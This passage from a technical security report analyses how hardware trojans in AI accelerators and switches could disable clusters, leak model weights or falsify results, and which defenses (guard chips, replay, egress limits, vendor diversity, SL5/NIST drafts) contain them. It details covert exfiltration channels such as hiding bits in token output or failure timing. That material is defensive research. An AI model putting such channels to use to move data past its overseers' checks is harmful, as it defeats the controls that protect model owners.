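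An owner who checks a GPU's results has to allow some difference from the expected values. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that Freivalds' check is exact in a finite field but needs a tolerance for the floating-point numbers that AI models normally use. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) sets its tolerance by measuring runs on honest GPUs. If the owner measured infected GPUs while their trojan was active, the tolerance might be wide enough to accept the trojan's errors.

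The low precision of AI arithmetic makes the tolerance larger. Many models are trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. In Lei and colleagues' tests, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger to be detected by comparing totals of rounded bfloat16 results than by comparing the more precise totals inside the chip. But an outside verifier receives only the rounded results. To use the more precise totals, it would have to trust the accelerator to report them correctly.

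A tolerance for rounding differences rarely hides a targeted error if the owner checks the affected computation. Changing a stop sign to a right-of-way sign, or one president to another, alters the result far more than normal rounding does. A tolerance can hide the error when a language model assigns two words almost equal probability, because a tiny error can then change which word it outputs. Usually, though, the owner's difficulty is getting the affected input into the sample that is checked.

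Broad degradation benefits much more from the tolerance. Ordinary rounding errors tend to cancel out, while a trojan could push every result slightly in the same direction. The owner can look for this push by averaging many comparisons. If it is a hundredth of the typical rounding difference, the owner needs about 90,000 independent comparisons to see it clearly, at three times the remaining uncertainty. But honest chips can also have a consistent bias, because some designs round down where others round to the nearest number. The owner would need to know the normal bias between the two designs before blaming a trojan.

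It is unclear how much an attacker could achieve within these limits. The experiments with altered tensor values show that large models tolerate a lot of noise. None of the trojan experiments described here planted a chosen behavior in a large model by introducing rounding-sized errors during training.

Using whole-number arithmetic for part of the work removes the need for a tolerance when comparing those results. Adding whole numbers in a different order gives the same total, as long as the total fits in the available bits, so different vendors' chips should agree exactly. Some companies already run finished models with 8-bit whole-number weights. Other steps, such as the exponentials in a language model's attention mechanism, normally still need floating-point numbers. A clean processor could also imitate the accelerator's exact order of operations and rounding in software, but this would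 be slow, and the vendor would have to document details it may prefer to keep secret.

### Link encryption, egress limits and air gaps

Authenticated link encryption protects results from tampering by chips without the key, but not by infected accelerators or by switches that add up gradients. To check those switches, the accelerators could use a test based on Freivalds' method. Each accelerator would multiply its gradients by the same random numbers, which the switch doesn't know, and add the products into a single number. The same calculation on the switch's total should give the sum of these numbers, apart from rounding. This would expose most errors by the switch with little overhead, but it wouldn't detect a false gradient from an accelerator.

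An egress limit can make targeted false results harder to prepare, but it doesn't stop false results altogether. Warnecke and colleagues' attacker needs a copy of the model to work out which parameters to replace, and the attack in *TFL* also requires the weights. If the weights never leave the cluster, the attacker has to guess or rely on a similar model. The limit doesn't help if the company publishes its weights, or against a crude trojan like the one in *FINN-Tro*, whose attacker needs neither the trained model nor its training data.

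An air gap keeps an attacker from programming a trojan directly over the internet, but a set of 30 replacement parameters might be small enough to hide in training data.

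## Small trusted devices that check what untrusted chips send out

Checking results and limiting outgoing traffic both require at least one trustworthy device. Nobody can establish that a modern accelerator is free of trojans, but this may be possible for a much smaller chip. Its designers can prove mathematically that the design is correct, a closely supervised factory can make it, and the buyer can inspect samples. A guard device is such a chip, placed so that everything an untrusted chip sends out must pass through it.

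*Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) explains why one simple chip might be enough. Checking a computation can be much simpler than performing it. Irreparable harm usually requires the system to send something outside, and checking what leaves is more practical than checking everything that happens inside. This reasoning applies well to stolen weights and wrong answers sent to users, but not to a kill switch, which does its harm without sending anything.

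### TrustGuard and its Sentry

TrustGuard, a Princeton University design for a computer with a single-core processor, puts a separate chip called the Sentry between the computer and its external connections. This Sentry is unrelated to NVIDIA's 2026 product of the same name, which monitors and isolates AI agents, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达，重大发布* (2026). Ghosh (2017), in *TrustGuard*, describes how the Princeton design works:

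1. A trusted authority signs the programs that may send data out, and the system verifies the signature before a program can do so.
2. The processor runs the program and sends the Sentry the results of its instructions, along with the instructions and data it fetches from memory.
3. The Sentry repeats each calculation, using its own copy of the processor's registers, and compares the results.
4. It checks data from memory against authentication codes made with a secret key. Each code covers the data, its address and a version number, so the Sentry notices if the memory alters a value, moves it or returns an old one.
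5. Outgoing data waits in a buffer until every calculation and memory value behind it has passed. If a check fails, the Sentry blocks the output and alerts the user.

If a program multiplies 1,000 by 3 and a trojan makes the processor return 4,000, the Sentry calculates 3,000 and blocks any output that depends on the wrong answer. If the trojan instead changes the 1,000 to 1,001 before the multiplication, the processor returns 3,003, but the Sentry's own register still contains 1,000, so it still calculates 3,000.

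The Sentry can run at half the processor's speed because it doesn't have to wait for one result before checking the next. It provisionally accepts the reported results and uses them to check several instructions at once. If a reported result is false, its own check will fail. In Ghosh's example, checking ten instructions one after another takes 40 clock cycles, while checking up to four at a time takes six.

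In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a 1 GHz Sentry slowed a 2 GHz processor by an average of 15.2% across 15 test programs and increased energy use by 41%. Halving the bandwidth between the two chips from 16 to 8 gigabytes a second increased the slowdown to 27.9%. In Ghosh's earlier simulations, the slowdown was 8.5%.

The Sentry's design takes 3,543 lines of code, compared with 7,270 for a simple processor and between 15,450 and 22,827 for three complex ones. Researchers have formally verified some simple processors, so verifying the Sentry looks realistic. However, an owner can't add a Sentry to an existing computer, because the manufacturer has to redesign the processor to report its results and handle the authentication codes.

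### Split execution and memory checkers

The two-chip design by Simha and colleagues needs no trusted chip, because the two chips check each other. Each chip removes one layer of encryption. Only the "gateway" chip is connected to memory, and it checks everything the "execution" chip tries to write there. The gateway can't read the program, because it lacks the key to the inner layer of encryption. If it alters the program, the execution chip receives invalid instructions and detects the change. Each chip also has a timer that reveals when the other has stopped.

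A trojan in only one of the chips therefore can't leak readable data through the system's normal connections. But the gateway doesn't repeat any calculations, so the execution chip could still encrypt and send a wrong result. Ghosh raises this objection to SHADE, a similar design in which two guard chips encrypt a processor's data twice. Simha and colleagues expect encryption in software to slow some programs about tenfold, and recommend dedicated circuits instead.

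*A Lightweight Security Checking Module to Protect Microprocessors against Hardware Trojan Horses* (Palumbo, Cassano and colleagues) describes a much simpler device that checks only which instructions a processor receives. It sits between a small processor and its instruction memory. When someone installs a program, the device records each instruction with its address, and it later raises an alarm if the processor fetches a combination it doesn't recognize.

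A complete table of possible combinations would need 2⁶⁴ bits, so the checker splits each combination into four pieces and records them in four tables of 65,536 bits each. Some false combinations pass because each of their pieces also occurs somewhere in the real program. In tests, the checker caught every attempt to fetch code from outside the program's memory, but it missed an average of 2.18% of altered instructions. It added about 0.5% to the processor's logic and 2.36% to its power use, without slowing it down. It doesn't check calculations, and Palumbo and colleagues say data theft and denial of service are outside its scope.

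### Verifiable ASICs

An ASIC is a chip designed for a particular job. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposes having a fast ASIC from an untrusted foundry produce a proof with each answer, and a slow chip from a trusted foundry check the proof. The paper's system, Zebra, works on computations made up of layers of additions and multiplications.

The trusted chip starts with the claimed output and asks random questions about it. The answers reduce the claim about the last layer to a claim about the layer before it. This continues back to the input, which the trusted chip already has and can check for itself. If the computation has d layers of G operations each and y outputs, a wrong answer passes with a probability below

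(⌈log₂ y⌉ + 5d log₂ G)/p,

where p is the prime number at which the arithmetic wraps around. For 20 layers of 16,384 operations, 16,384 outputs and p = 2⁶¹ − 1, this is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the trojan works.

The trusted chip doesn't save much work, however. By Zebra's formula, it needs about 100,000 multiplications to check this computation of 328,000 operations, mostly to handle the inputs and outputs. Zebra is better than running the whole computation on the trusted chip only if the untrusted foundry is more than a decade ahead and the computation has tens of thousands of operations. In two test applications, the gain was two- to threefold. Even then, Zebra uses orders of magnitude more resources than running the computation on the untrusted chip without a proof.

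Zebra's design also assumes a supply of precomputed data for its questions. At 10,000 computations a second, a 10 TB hard drive would last about a day, and someone would have to keep delivering new ones. A follow-up paper, *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017), calls this assumption "preposterous." The paper's new system, Giraffe, breaks even when it runs about 30 copies of a computation on different inputs, even with the precomputation included. It still requires a large gap between the two foundries' technology.

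An AI service runs the same model on many users' inputs, which suits Giraffe. But language models also use comparisons, exponentials and rounded numbers, which take a lot of computation to express in these proofs.

| Design | Guarantee | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustGuard | Output comes only from correctly run, approved software | 15% slower, 41% more energy | The Sentry is honest |
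| Simha and colleagues' two chips | Neither chip alone can leak readable data | Not measured | The two foundries don't collude |
| Palumbo and colleagues' checker | An alarm if the processor fetches code from outside the program | 0.5% more logic, 2.36% more power | The checker is honest |
| Zebra | Wrong results almost never pass | Orders of magnitude above unchecked execution | The slow chip and its precomputed data are trustworthy |

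### The three payloads

TrustGuard prevents a trojan from sending out a wrong result. It also prevents a trojan from copying weights directly to the network, because no approved program would have produced that output. The Sentry works without identifying the trojan or its trigger. But it relies on the approved software, and would release a secret if a flaw in that software exposed one.

A guard can't make a dead chip work, but it can report that the chip has stopped sending data, which helps the owner switch to spare hardware sooner. A guard can also make a shutdown easier to cause, since a trojan only has to keep producing wrong results for the guard to block. A second guard on a separate route would keep the system connected if the first fails, but both would have to be trustworthy, because a trojan could leak data through either one.

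Guards are better suited to inference than to training. During inference, a guard can check each answer on its way out. A training run may send out very little for weeks and then deliver the finished weights, which depend on everything the cluster has calculated. Zhang and colleagues guarantee that the system's output is correct, but not that its internal state is. A guard would have to check the whole training run to give the finished weights the same guarantee.

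### Hidden messages in correct output

A trojan can leak a secret without changing the text of an answer, by sending signals through timing, energy use or deliberate failures. Zhang and colleagues exclude these signals from TrustGuard's guarantee.

A guard could hide small timing differences by releasing answers only once a second, but a trojan could still signal one bit by delaying an answer until the next release. At 1,000 answers a second, a 256-bit key could leak in about a quarter of a second. Releasing every answer a fixed time after its request, such as ten seconds, works better. The timing then reveals nothing unless the chip misses the deadline, but every user has to wait as long as the slowest answer takes.

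Deliberate failures are harder to deal with. In the Zebra paper, Wahby and colleagues point out that an untrusted chip can control when it fails a check and may be able to disguise these failures as ordinary hardware faults. If a trojan can fail at any of 1,024 moments, the timing of each failure can leak ten bits, so 26 failures are enough to leak a 256-bit key. Removing each chip after its first failure would not stop the leak if thousands of others have the same trojan and hold the same key.

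A chip can also hide a message in the content of an answer if it has any choice about that content. In TrustGuard, the program and its input determine the output, so the chip has no choice. For a language model, the guard should supply the random seed, but Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding still leaves the chip some freedom.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates this freedom at about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, a trojan could hide 40 megabits a second in their output and leak a 1 TB model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the whole cluster generates text at full speed and the attacker controls every answer. At about four bytes per token, the cluster would produce roughly 140 TB of text a day, far more than the 1 TB a day assumed earlier for a busy public service, and an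 egress limit would keep most of it inside the cluster.

### Exact checks of inexact arithmetic

The Sentry can require an exact match because a processor's instruction set defines the correct result of each instruction. The rounding differences described earlier prevent a guard from requiring an exact match when it checks an accelerator whose design differs from its own.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* reports that many systems can already reproduce inference results bit for bit if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. It adds that DeepSeek has released software that makes a large production model's results repeatable, supposedly with little slowdown. Repeatable results would remove most of the freedom that rounding gives a trojan to choose between outputs. But a guard made from the same hardware could contain the same trojan.

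The paper also discusses extending existing simulations of tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply matrices, to whole inference pipelines. This could help with the slow but exact method mentioned earlier, in which a clean processor reproduces a GPU's rounding.

### The speed of a guard on an older process

Repeating every calculation, as the Sentry does, is impractical for an accelerator. The Sentry can check at most eight instructions per clock cycle, or 8 billion a second at 1 GHz. An accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ multiplications a second does 125,000 times as many operations. Even for multicore processors, Zhang and colleagues think one Sentry per core would need an infeasible amount of bandwidth. Those Sentries would probably have to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor, so the untrusted foundry would make them too.

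They suggest letting programmers write a short program that validates the result of a longer one. The untrusted processor runs both, and the Sentry checks only the validation program. In an AI server, this program could apply Freivalds' check to the accelerator's matrix products. For the 10,000-wide matrices in the earlier example, each round of the check needs about 300 billion multiplications a second. The processor in the TrustGuard simulations can complete at most 16 billion instructions a second, so at one multiplication per instruction it could check at most about 5% of the products.

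A guard built specifically for Freivalds' check could do more, depending on the manufacturing process. The first three rows of this table come from the Zebra paper's measurements of simulated circuits, and the last two apply those measurements to one round of the check for one accelerator.

| | 350 nm process | 45 nm process |
|---|---|---|
| Time per multiplication | 26 ns | 2.3 ns |
| Energy per multiplication | 220 nJ | 0.21 nJ |
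| Area of one multiplier | 2.7 mm² | 0.069 mm² |
| Power for the check | 66 kW | 63 W |
| Total area of multipliers | 21,000 mm² | 48 mm² |

The guard would need more than a hundred large chips for each accelerator at 350 nm, but at 45 nm its multipliers would fit on one small chip. These figures are for exact 61-bit integers. Shorter numbers would need less power and area, but the guard would also need circuits for addition, memory and communication. Moving the data would remain a bottleneck, because the 400 gigabytes a second calculated earlier is 25 times what TrustGuard's connection carries.

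A guard at the cluster's outside connection has much less data to handle. The busy public service described earlier sends only about 12 MB a second, which a small chip made on an old process could handle. The chip couldn't run the model to check whether an answer was correct, but it could hold each answer until a separate verification server, also free of the trojan, had approved it.

### A guard from the attacker's foundry

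A checker offers little protection if the attacker can also alter it. DIVA, an older design for catching accidental errors, puts its checker on the same chip as the processor. Zhang and colleagues argue that anyone who tampers with the processor during manufacture could tamper with the checker too. Putting the checker on a separate chip from the same foundry leaves a similar weakness. As with two encryptors in series, using separate foundries cuts the chance that an attacker compromises both chips, from 2.2% to 0.5% in an illustrative estimate.

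Ghosh proposes making the Sentry at a trusted factory, possibly with technology a few generations old. The loss of speed depends on which factories the owner trusts. In 2016, Wahby and colleagues gave the example of India, whose 800 nm technology was 25 years behind the most advanced foundries. They estimated that a chip's area multiplied by its energy use would be 100 million times higher with the older technology. An owner who trusts Intel or Samsung would give up far less.

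The Ruhr University Bochum test suggests that a guard made on an older process is also easier to inspect, and a small guard has fewer cells to examine.

Programmable chips are convenient for building guards in small numbers, and Zhang and colleagues used one from Xilinx for their prototype. But Xilinx designed its chips and paid other companies to manufacture them. An owner who buys a programmable chip for a guard therefore has to find out which foundry made it.

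Even a trojan-free guard needs protection from the chip it checks. Wahby and colleagues suggest that it may need its own power supply and shielding, so that the untrusted chip can't disable it or read its secrets. Ghosh also requires the circuit board to be assembled in a trusted location, because a single hidden connection could let data bypass the Sentry.

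## Which combination of defenses covers which payload

A guard can keep stolen weights and wrong answers from leaving a cluster, but it can't restart dead chips. The other defenses have gaps too. The table shows how well each defense works alone, assuming that every chip of one design has the trojan and that the devices running the defense are clean. In the table, "network chip" means a switch or network card inside the cluster.

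| Defense | Disable: accelerator | Disable: network chip | Leak: accelerator | Leak: network chip | Falsify: accelerator | Falsify: network chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger blocking | Prevents remote commands; nothing against dates | Prevents remote commands; nothing against dates | Nothing if always on | Nothing if always on | Limits; some data triggers still arrive | Limits; traffic volume can still be a trigger |
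| Vendor diversity | Limits; other vendors' chips keep working | Limits, if each vendor's switches form a separate network | Nothing; more designs could leak | Nothing; more designs could leak | Limits in inference; nothing in training | Limits in inference; nothing in training |
| Spare capacity and checkpoints | Allows recovery, if the spares are clean | Allows recovery, if the spares are clean | Nothing; adds copies of the model | Nothing; adds copies of the model | Allows recovery, once another defense reveals the error | Allows recovery, once another defense reveals the error |
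| Link encryption | Nothing | Nothing; the chip can drop every message | Nothing; the chip has the key | Prevents, if the chip has no key | Nothing; the chip's errors carry valid tags | Prevents, if the chip has no key |
| Egress limits | Nothing | Nothing | Limits theft of weights; nothing for keys | Limits theft of weights; nothing for keys | Nothing, but targeted errors are harder to plan | Nothing, but targeted errors are harder to plan |
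| Shielding | Prevents radio triggers only | Prevents radio triggers only | Limits radio and power-line leaks | Limits radio and power-line leaks | Prevents radio triggers only | Prevents radio triggers only |
| Replay and voting | Limits with a majority vote; a unanimous rule makes it worse | Nothing, unless the copies use separate networks | Limits messages hidden in answers | Limits messages hidden in answers, if the check happens at the exit | Voting prevents; replay reveals | Reveals, if the check covers the transfer |
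| Guard devices | Reveals the outage | Reveals the outage | Prevents direct copying; limits hidden signals | Prevents direct copying; limits hidden signals | Prevents, for answers the guard can check | Prevents, for answers the guard can check |

Vendor diversity protects inference from corrupted results better than it protects training. If one vendor's chips give wrong answers during inference, users on other vendors' chips still get correct ones. In training, the accelerators add up their gradients, so one vendor's false gradients affect every copy of the model.

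Replay can miss a network chip's errors. Suppose an accelerator sends a gradient of 5 and a switch changes it to 6. A verifier that repeats only the receiving accelerator's work starts from 6 and finds no mistake. To catch the change, the verifier has to compare the value sent with the value received, or repeat the whole step from the original data on a separate network.

Link encryption protects most of the data that a network chip could steal or alter. No defense does the same for an accelerator, so leaks and false results from accelerators are harder to defend against.

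SAFER PATH, by Beaumont and colleagues, comes closest to covering all three payloads with one mechanism, but an owner can't add it to finished accelerators. A cluster therefore needs several defenses.

### The smallest useful combinations

Recovering from a kill switch takes both vendor diversity and spare capacity with checkpoints. Spares with the same trojan are useless, and a second vendor helps little if its chips can do only a tenth of the work. The owner needs both defenses for every kind of chip that can stop the cluster, not only the accelerators.

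To protect weights in an isolated cluster, an owner needs an egress limit and shielding. The limit applies at the boundary, so it works whether the trojan is in an accelerator or a switch. In an isolated cluster, the owner can set it low enough that stealing the weights over the network would take years. Shielding covers the routes that bypass the network. Discarded drives and boards also have to stay in the building until the owner destroys them.

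A busy public service can't use such a low limit, so it also needs to check answers on clean chips and have a guard withhold any that fail. A hidden theft could still finish within weeks, so this combination only delays it.

Defending against false results from accelerators requires combining replay with vendor diversity, so that the computation is rerun on a different design. Link encryption stops network chips from altering data in transit if the accelerators add up the gradients themselves.

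To cover all three payloads, an isolated cluster needs six of the eight defenses, all except trigger blocking and guard devices. An owner could leave out link encryption if they replayed whole training steps on a separate network with different switches. The replay would expose a switch's errors, and the egress limit would slow the theft of any weights the switch could read. But the replay system would have to be large enough to hold the whole model, while encrypting the links seems to cost little.

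| Goal | Smallest useful set | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Resume work after a kill switch | Vendor diversity; spare capacity and checkpoints | The attacker can't disable both vendors' chips |
| Protect weights in an isolated cluster | Egress limit; shielding | Clean hardware enforces the limit |
| Protect weights in a public service | Egress limit; shielding; replay of answers; guard | The model loses its value before a slow theft finishes |
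| Catch false results | Vendor diversity; replay; link encryption | The two designs don't make matching errors, and the errors are larger than normal rounding |
| All three in an isolated cluster | Vendor diversity; spare capacity and checkpoints; link encryption; egress limit; shielding; replay | All of the above except the one for public services |

None of these sets includes trigger blocking, because it fails against trojans that activate on a calendar date or are always on. It is still worth using because it can stop some attacks before they start and adds little overhead. Waksman and Sethumadhavan's *Silencing Hardware Backdoors* reports negligible performance losses for methods built into the chip. An isolated cluster's air gap already blocks remote commands with no added overhead.

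### Conflicts between defenses

Encryption hides traffic from the owner's monitoring tools as well as from infected switches. Inside a training cluster, the owner loses less monitoring ability than it might seem. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the networks between accelerators have no points where an owner could inspect traffic, and that ordinary monitoring may not keep up with the volume. The cluster's boundary is a better place to inspect data because far less passes through it. A guard there needs a key to read outgoing answers, but not the key that protects the weights.

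Even when traffic is encrypted, an owner can monitor how much data each chip sends, when, and to which other chips. Padding messages to a standard size would hide this pattern from a trojan in a switch, but also from the owner, who might have used it to notice a leak.

If an encryptor between sites fails open, traffic leaves unencrypted. Failing closed is safer for the weights because all traffic stops, but a trojan can then cause an outage by making the encryptor fail. An owner can make outages less harmful by adding a second route or making the sites less dependent on each other. Two sites that combine gradients every ten seconds stop as soon as the link fails, while two that exchange updates once a day can work through an outage of several hours.

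Tight egress limits also make it hard to train one model at several sites. For a model with a trillion weights, a full set of gradients at 2 bytes each is 2 terabytes. Exchanging it every ten seconds takes 200 gigabytes a second in each direction. Exchanging updates of the same size once a day reduces the average to 23 megabytes a second, but with a limit of 1 megabyte a second, each exchange would still take 23 days.

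The SL5 draft proposes carrying large transfers on encrypted drives. This keeps the network limit low, but it gives an attacker another copy to steal, which they could decrypt with a leaked key.

Each replica is another place to steal the data, a conflict between redundancy and confidentiality that Trouessin and colleagues described in 1991. They wanted security to depend on as small a trusted area as possible, because nobody can trust every processor on a network. For an AI cluster, this suggests deciding which chips currently need the weights and keeping the weights off the rest.

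### Weights on one vendor's chips, reserve and checks on another's

Suppose an owner needs 60,000 accelerators to run a secret model. The owner buys 60,000 from vendor A and 40,000 of the same speed from vendor B, then divides them into three groups:

- Vendor A's 60,000 chips hold the weights and do the normal work, behind an egress limit and shielding.
- A group of 600 of vendor B's chips replays 1% of that work. These chips need the weights too, so the owner puts them in a separate shielded room. Data enters over a one-way link, and the only output is a pass-or-fail signal of one bit per second. Staff enter the room to investigate a failure.
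- The other 39,400 of vendor B's chips are the reserve. They run public models, process data or do other work that doesn't need the secret weights.

If vendor A's chips fail, staff load an offline checkpoint onto vendor B's chips, which can do two-thirds of the normal work. The checking group should have no keys that open anything outside its room, because even a leak of one bit per second can expose a key within minutes.

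The table uses the illustrative risks from earlier, a 5% chance that an attacker compromises each vendor separately and a 2% chance for each foundry.

| Arrangement | At least one vendor's chips could leak the weights | Attacker could disable both vendors' chips |
|---|---|---|
| Same foundry, weights on all chips | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| Same foundry, arrangement above | 6.9% | 2.2% |
| Separate foundries, weights on all chips | 13.3% | 0.5% |
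| Separate foundries, arrangement above | 6.9% | 0.5% |

The leak figures for this arrangement leave out the checking group because its output is far too slow to leak a model. An attacker who wants vendor B's chips to approve vendor A's errors has to compromise both vendors, so that risk is no higher than the one in the last column. It is probably lower, because the errors also have to match.

A shutdown should make the owner more suspicious of the reserve if both vendors use the same foundry. Finding a trojan in vendor A's chips then raises the chance of one in vendor B's from 6.9% to about 33% (2.2% divided by 6.9%, using unrounded figures), because the foundry is now a likely source. With separate foundries, the chance stays at 6.9%.

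It is somewhat reassuring if vendor B's chips keep working through the attack, since an attacker who controlled both vendors' chips might have disabled both. But an attacker who wanted the weights could leave vendor B's chips running and wait for the owner to load the model onto them. The owner should move the egress limit and shielding to those chips before loading anything.

This arrangement gives up a lot of flexibility. Two-fifths of the accelerators can't work on the secret model during normal operation, so the owner can't combine both fleets for one large training run. A kill switch in vendor A's chips stops the model completely until the reserve takes over, whereas a mixed fleet could keep part of an inference service running. Engineers have to maintain and test the model's software on both vendors' chips. The arrangement also doesn't protect against losing both vendors at once, and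 vendor A's chips can still leak keys.

### What the SL5 and NIST drafts cover

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the SL5 standard in March 2026. The June 4 update, also numbered 0.1, lists 43 controls in ten families. The standard is meant to protect against state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion. This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip features, so later versions may fill some of its gaps.

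The draft is strongest against leaks. It combines an air gap, a hardware limit on outgoing data, radio shielding and encryption between accelerators. Where traffic from a weight enclave leaves the protected area, it requires even encrypted cables to run through hardened conduit or carriers with alarms. Most of these defenses are outside the accelerator, so they would still slow leaks from an infected one. The draft protects encryption keys less well. It puts them in a secure store inside the accelerator that the host can't read, but a trojan in that accelerator might be able to.

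The required encryption helps prevent false results by protecting data from tampering between accelerators. The draft also sends all outside data through a staging area, where software screens it for malicious content and staff review the items it flags. The screening looks for attacks on models, such as poisoned training data. It might catch some data triggers for hidden circuits by chance, but a trigger could be any harmless-looking sequence of words. The draft requires accelerators to check that their code is approved, but it doesn't require anyone to repeat their calculations on a different chip.

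The draft gives kill switches the least attention. It recommends using several suppliers but doesn't specify how much spare capacity to keep. Its ten control families don't include contingency planning, the NIST category that covers backups and recovery. Thiergart and colleagues expect owners to add most controls from existing high-security standards, which should include ordinary backup plans. Those plans would still need to account for which foundry made the spare chips.

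Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, the owner has to test a sample. The tests check that the host can't read protected memory, that the chip's proof of identity is valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A chip with a dormant trojan could pass all three. According to the draft itself, backdoors added during manufacture can "bypass all other security mechanisms."

That statement is right about mechanisms inside the chip but too pessimistic about the whole standard. A trojan in an accelerator can't remove the shielding around a rack or a bandwidth limit that separate, clean hardware enforces. The statement applies best to kill switches and false results, because the draft has few defenses against them outside the accelerator.

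The underlying problem is old. Trouessin and colleagues considered a tamper-proof "black box" that receives encrypted data, decrypts it, does the computation and encrypts the result. One drawback they listed was that an attacker might replace the box with a Trojan horse. Today's protected accelerators use much the same design.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices at AI companies fall short of SL5. MATS, a research training program, says the SL5 team is building mock data centers in coordination with AI companies. These centers would be a good place to rehearse losing every chip from one vendor.

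The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson is broader and less demanding. Its comment period closed on September 25, 2026. The draft warns that states may install backdoors in accelerators and networking equipment, and describes the hardware supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured. However, it leaves supply chain security to a separate project, along with buildings, power and cooling.

Its advice on recovery is more detailed than SL5's. Besides checkpoints and spare hardware, Guo and Tomlinson recommend "dynamic replay." If one machine fails during a training step, the surviving machines redo only the work it lost, without going back to a checkpoint. This would help with scattered failures and with a kill switch in a small share of the chips, but not if too few machines survive.

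The NIST draft attributes silent data corruption to defective chips that passed their factory tests. It suggests software checks, hardware screening and redundancy. Redundancy could also expose a trojan's errors if the second computation ran on a chip of a different design, but the draft doesn't recommend using one.

The draft suggests capping traffic in and out of some high-security data centers to limit leaks. It also recommends logging users' requests and the model's answers. If the logs included the random seeds, an owner could later regenerate a sample of the answers to look for hidden messages.

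Guo and Tomlinson also recommend "zero trust," which means checking the identity and permissions of every user, device and program at each request. They say this prevents theft of a model "even if one component is compromised." That may be true if the component is a switch without a key, but not if it is an accelerator, which has permission to read the weights and could leak them without making a suspicious request.

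| Payload and location | SL5 draft | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|
| Disable, either chip | Limits, if the owner finds several suppliers | Allows recovery, if enough healthy chips remain |
| Leak, accelerator | Limits theft of weights; nothing for keys | Limits theft of weights, if the owner caps outgoing traffic |
| Leak, network chip | Prevents, if the chip has no key | Prevents, if encryption covers the link and the chip has no key |
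| Falsify, accelerator | Nothing | Reveals errors that the checking chip doesn't share |
| Falsify, network chip | Prevents, if the chip has no key | Prevents, if authenticated encryption covers the link and the chip has no key |

### Four threats that no cluster design contains

If a kill switch **simultaneously shut down chips from every vendor that uses one foundry**, most owners couldn't buy enough chips elsewhere to replace their fleets, because nearly all leading accelerators come from TSMC. More production of advanced chips at other foundries would help most, but it would take years. Until then, governments could keep a shared reserve of chips from another foundry for essential services.

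Governments could also try to deter the attack. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. Its top-rated area was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Deterrence depends on identifying the attacker, which could be difficult if one foundry employee inserted the trojan for an unknown government. But a state that relies on the same chips already has some reason not to sabotage them.

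An outside laboratory could give early warning of simple date triggers by running samples of every vendor's chips with their clocks set a year ahead. A trojan that relied only on the clock would then activate in the laboratory first. One that also checked for dates in ordinary data might not activate, so a test that found nothing wouldn't prove the chips safe.

The foundry could make the attack harder by requiring two people to approve any change to a layout, and by comparing the final file with the designer's before making masks. This would hinder a lone employee but not a foundry whose management was involved. The SL5 draft asks owners to pass security requirements down to their suppliers' subcontractors, which would include foundries. A single owner may struggle to enforce this because there are few AI hardware vendors, which weakens buyers' bargaining position, according to the Foundation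 for American Innovation. Several large buyers acting together, or a government, would have more influence.

**Leaks of short secrets.** A trojan can send out a 256-bit key through almost any channel, so the most useful protection is to keep attackers away from whatever the key unlocks. Outside the cluster, this means physically controlling encrypted backups and drives in transit. A storage company that holds a backup can help by limiting who can download it and reporting unusual access.

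Gekker and colleagues ranked a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth in importance. This would be specialized hardware that protects a model's weights from theft or misuse. A module made by a different foundry could keep long-term keys away from the accelerators. But if it passed readable weights to an infected accelerator, the trojan could still copy them. To prevent that, the module would have to do the model's arithmetic itself, which would make it an accelerator the owner had to trust.

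If the worker and checker chips make the same error, comparing their results won't reveal it. An independent organization with hardware from another foundry could repeat some of the work, but giving it the secret weights would create another place for them to leak. It would be safer for the owner and the outside organization to run a public model on the same inputs and compare the results. This might expose a trojan that corrupts everything, but not one that activates only on a pattern in the owner's private data.

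Cluster owners could also share unexplained mismatches with each other. A company might blame a wrong result on a bad batch of chips, but would have reason to suspect the design if four other companies got the same result. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked better sharing of incidents and threat information second in importance.

An infected guard could let stolen data or false answers through, and the owner might have no other check at the exit. Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting their Sentry through formal verification, supervised manufacture and a choice of suppliers, but few owners could arrange all three alone.

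The US government's Trusted Foundry program might be able to make such chips. Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can use it only on government contracts, but suggest that it could supply some components if the government cooperates. Owners could share the cost of one open design, and several laboratories could inspect samples from each production run. But if every AI company bought the same guard from the same factory, an attacker who compromised that factory could get past all of them. The companies would therefore need at least two designs from separate foundries.
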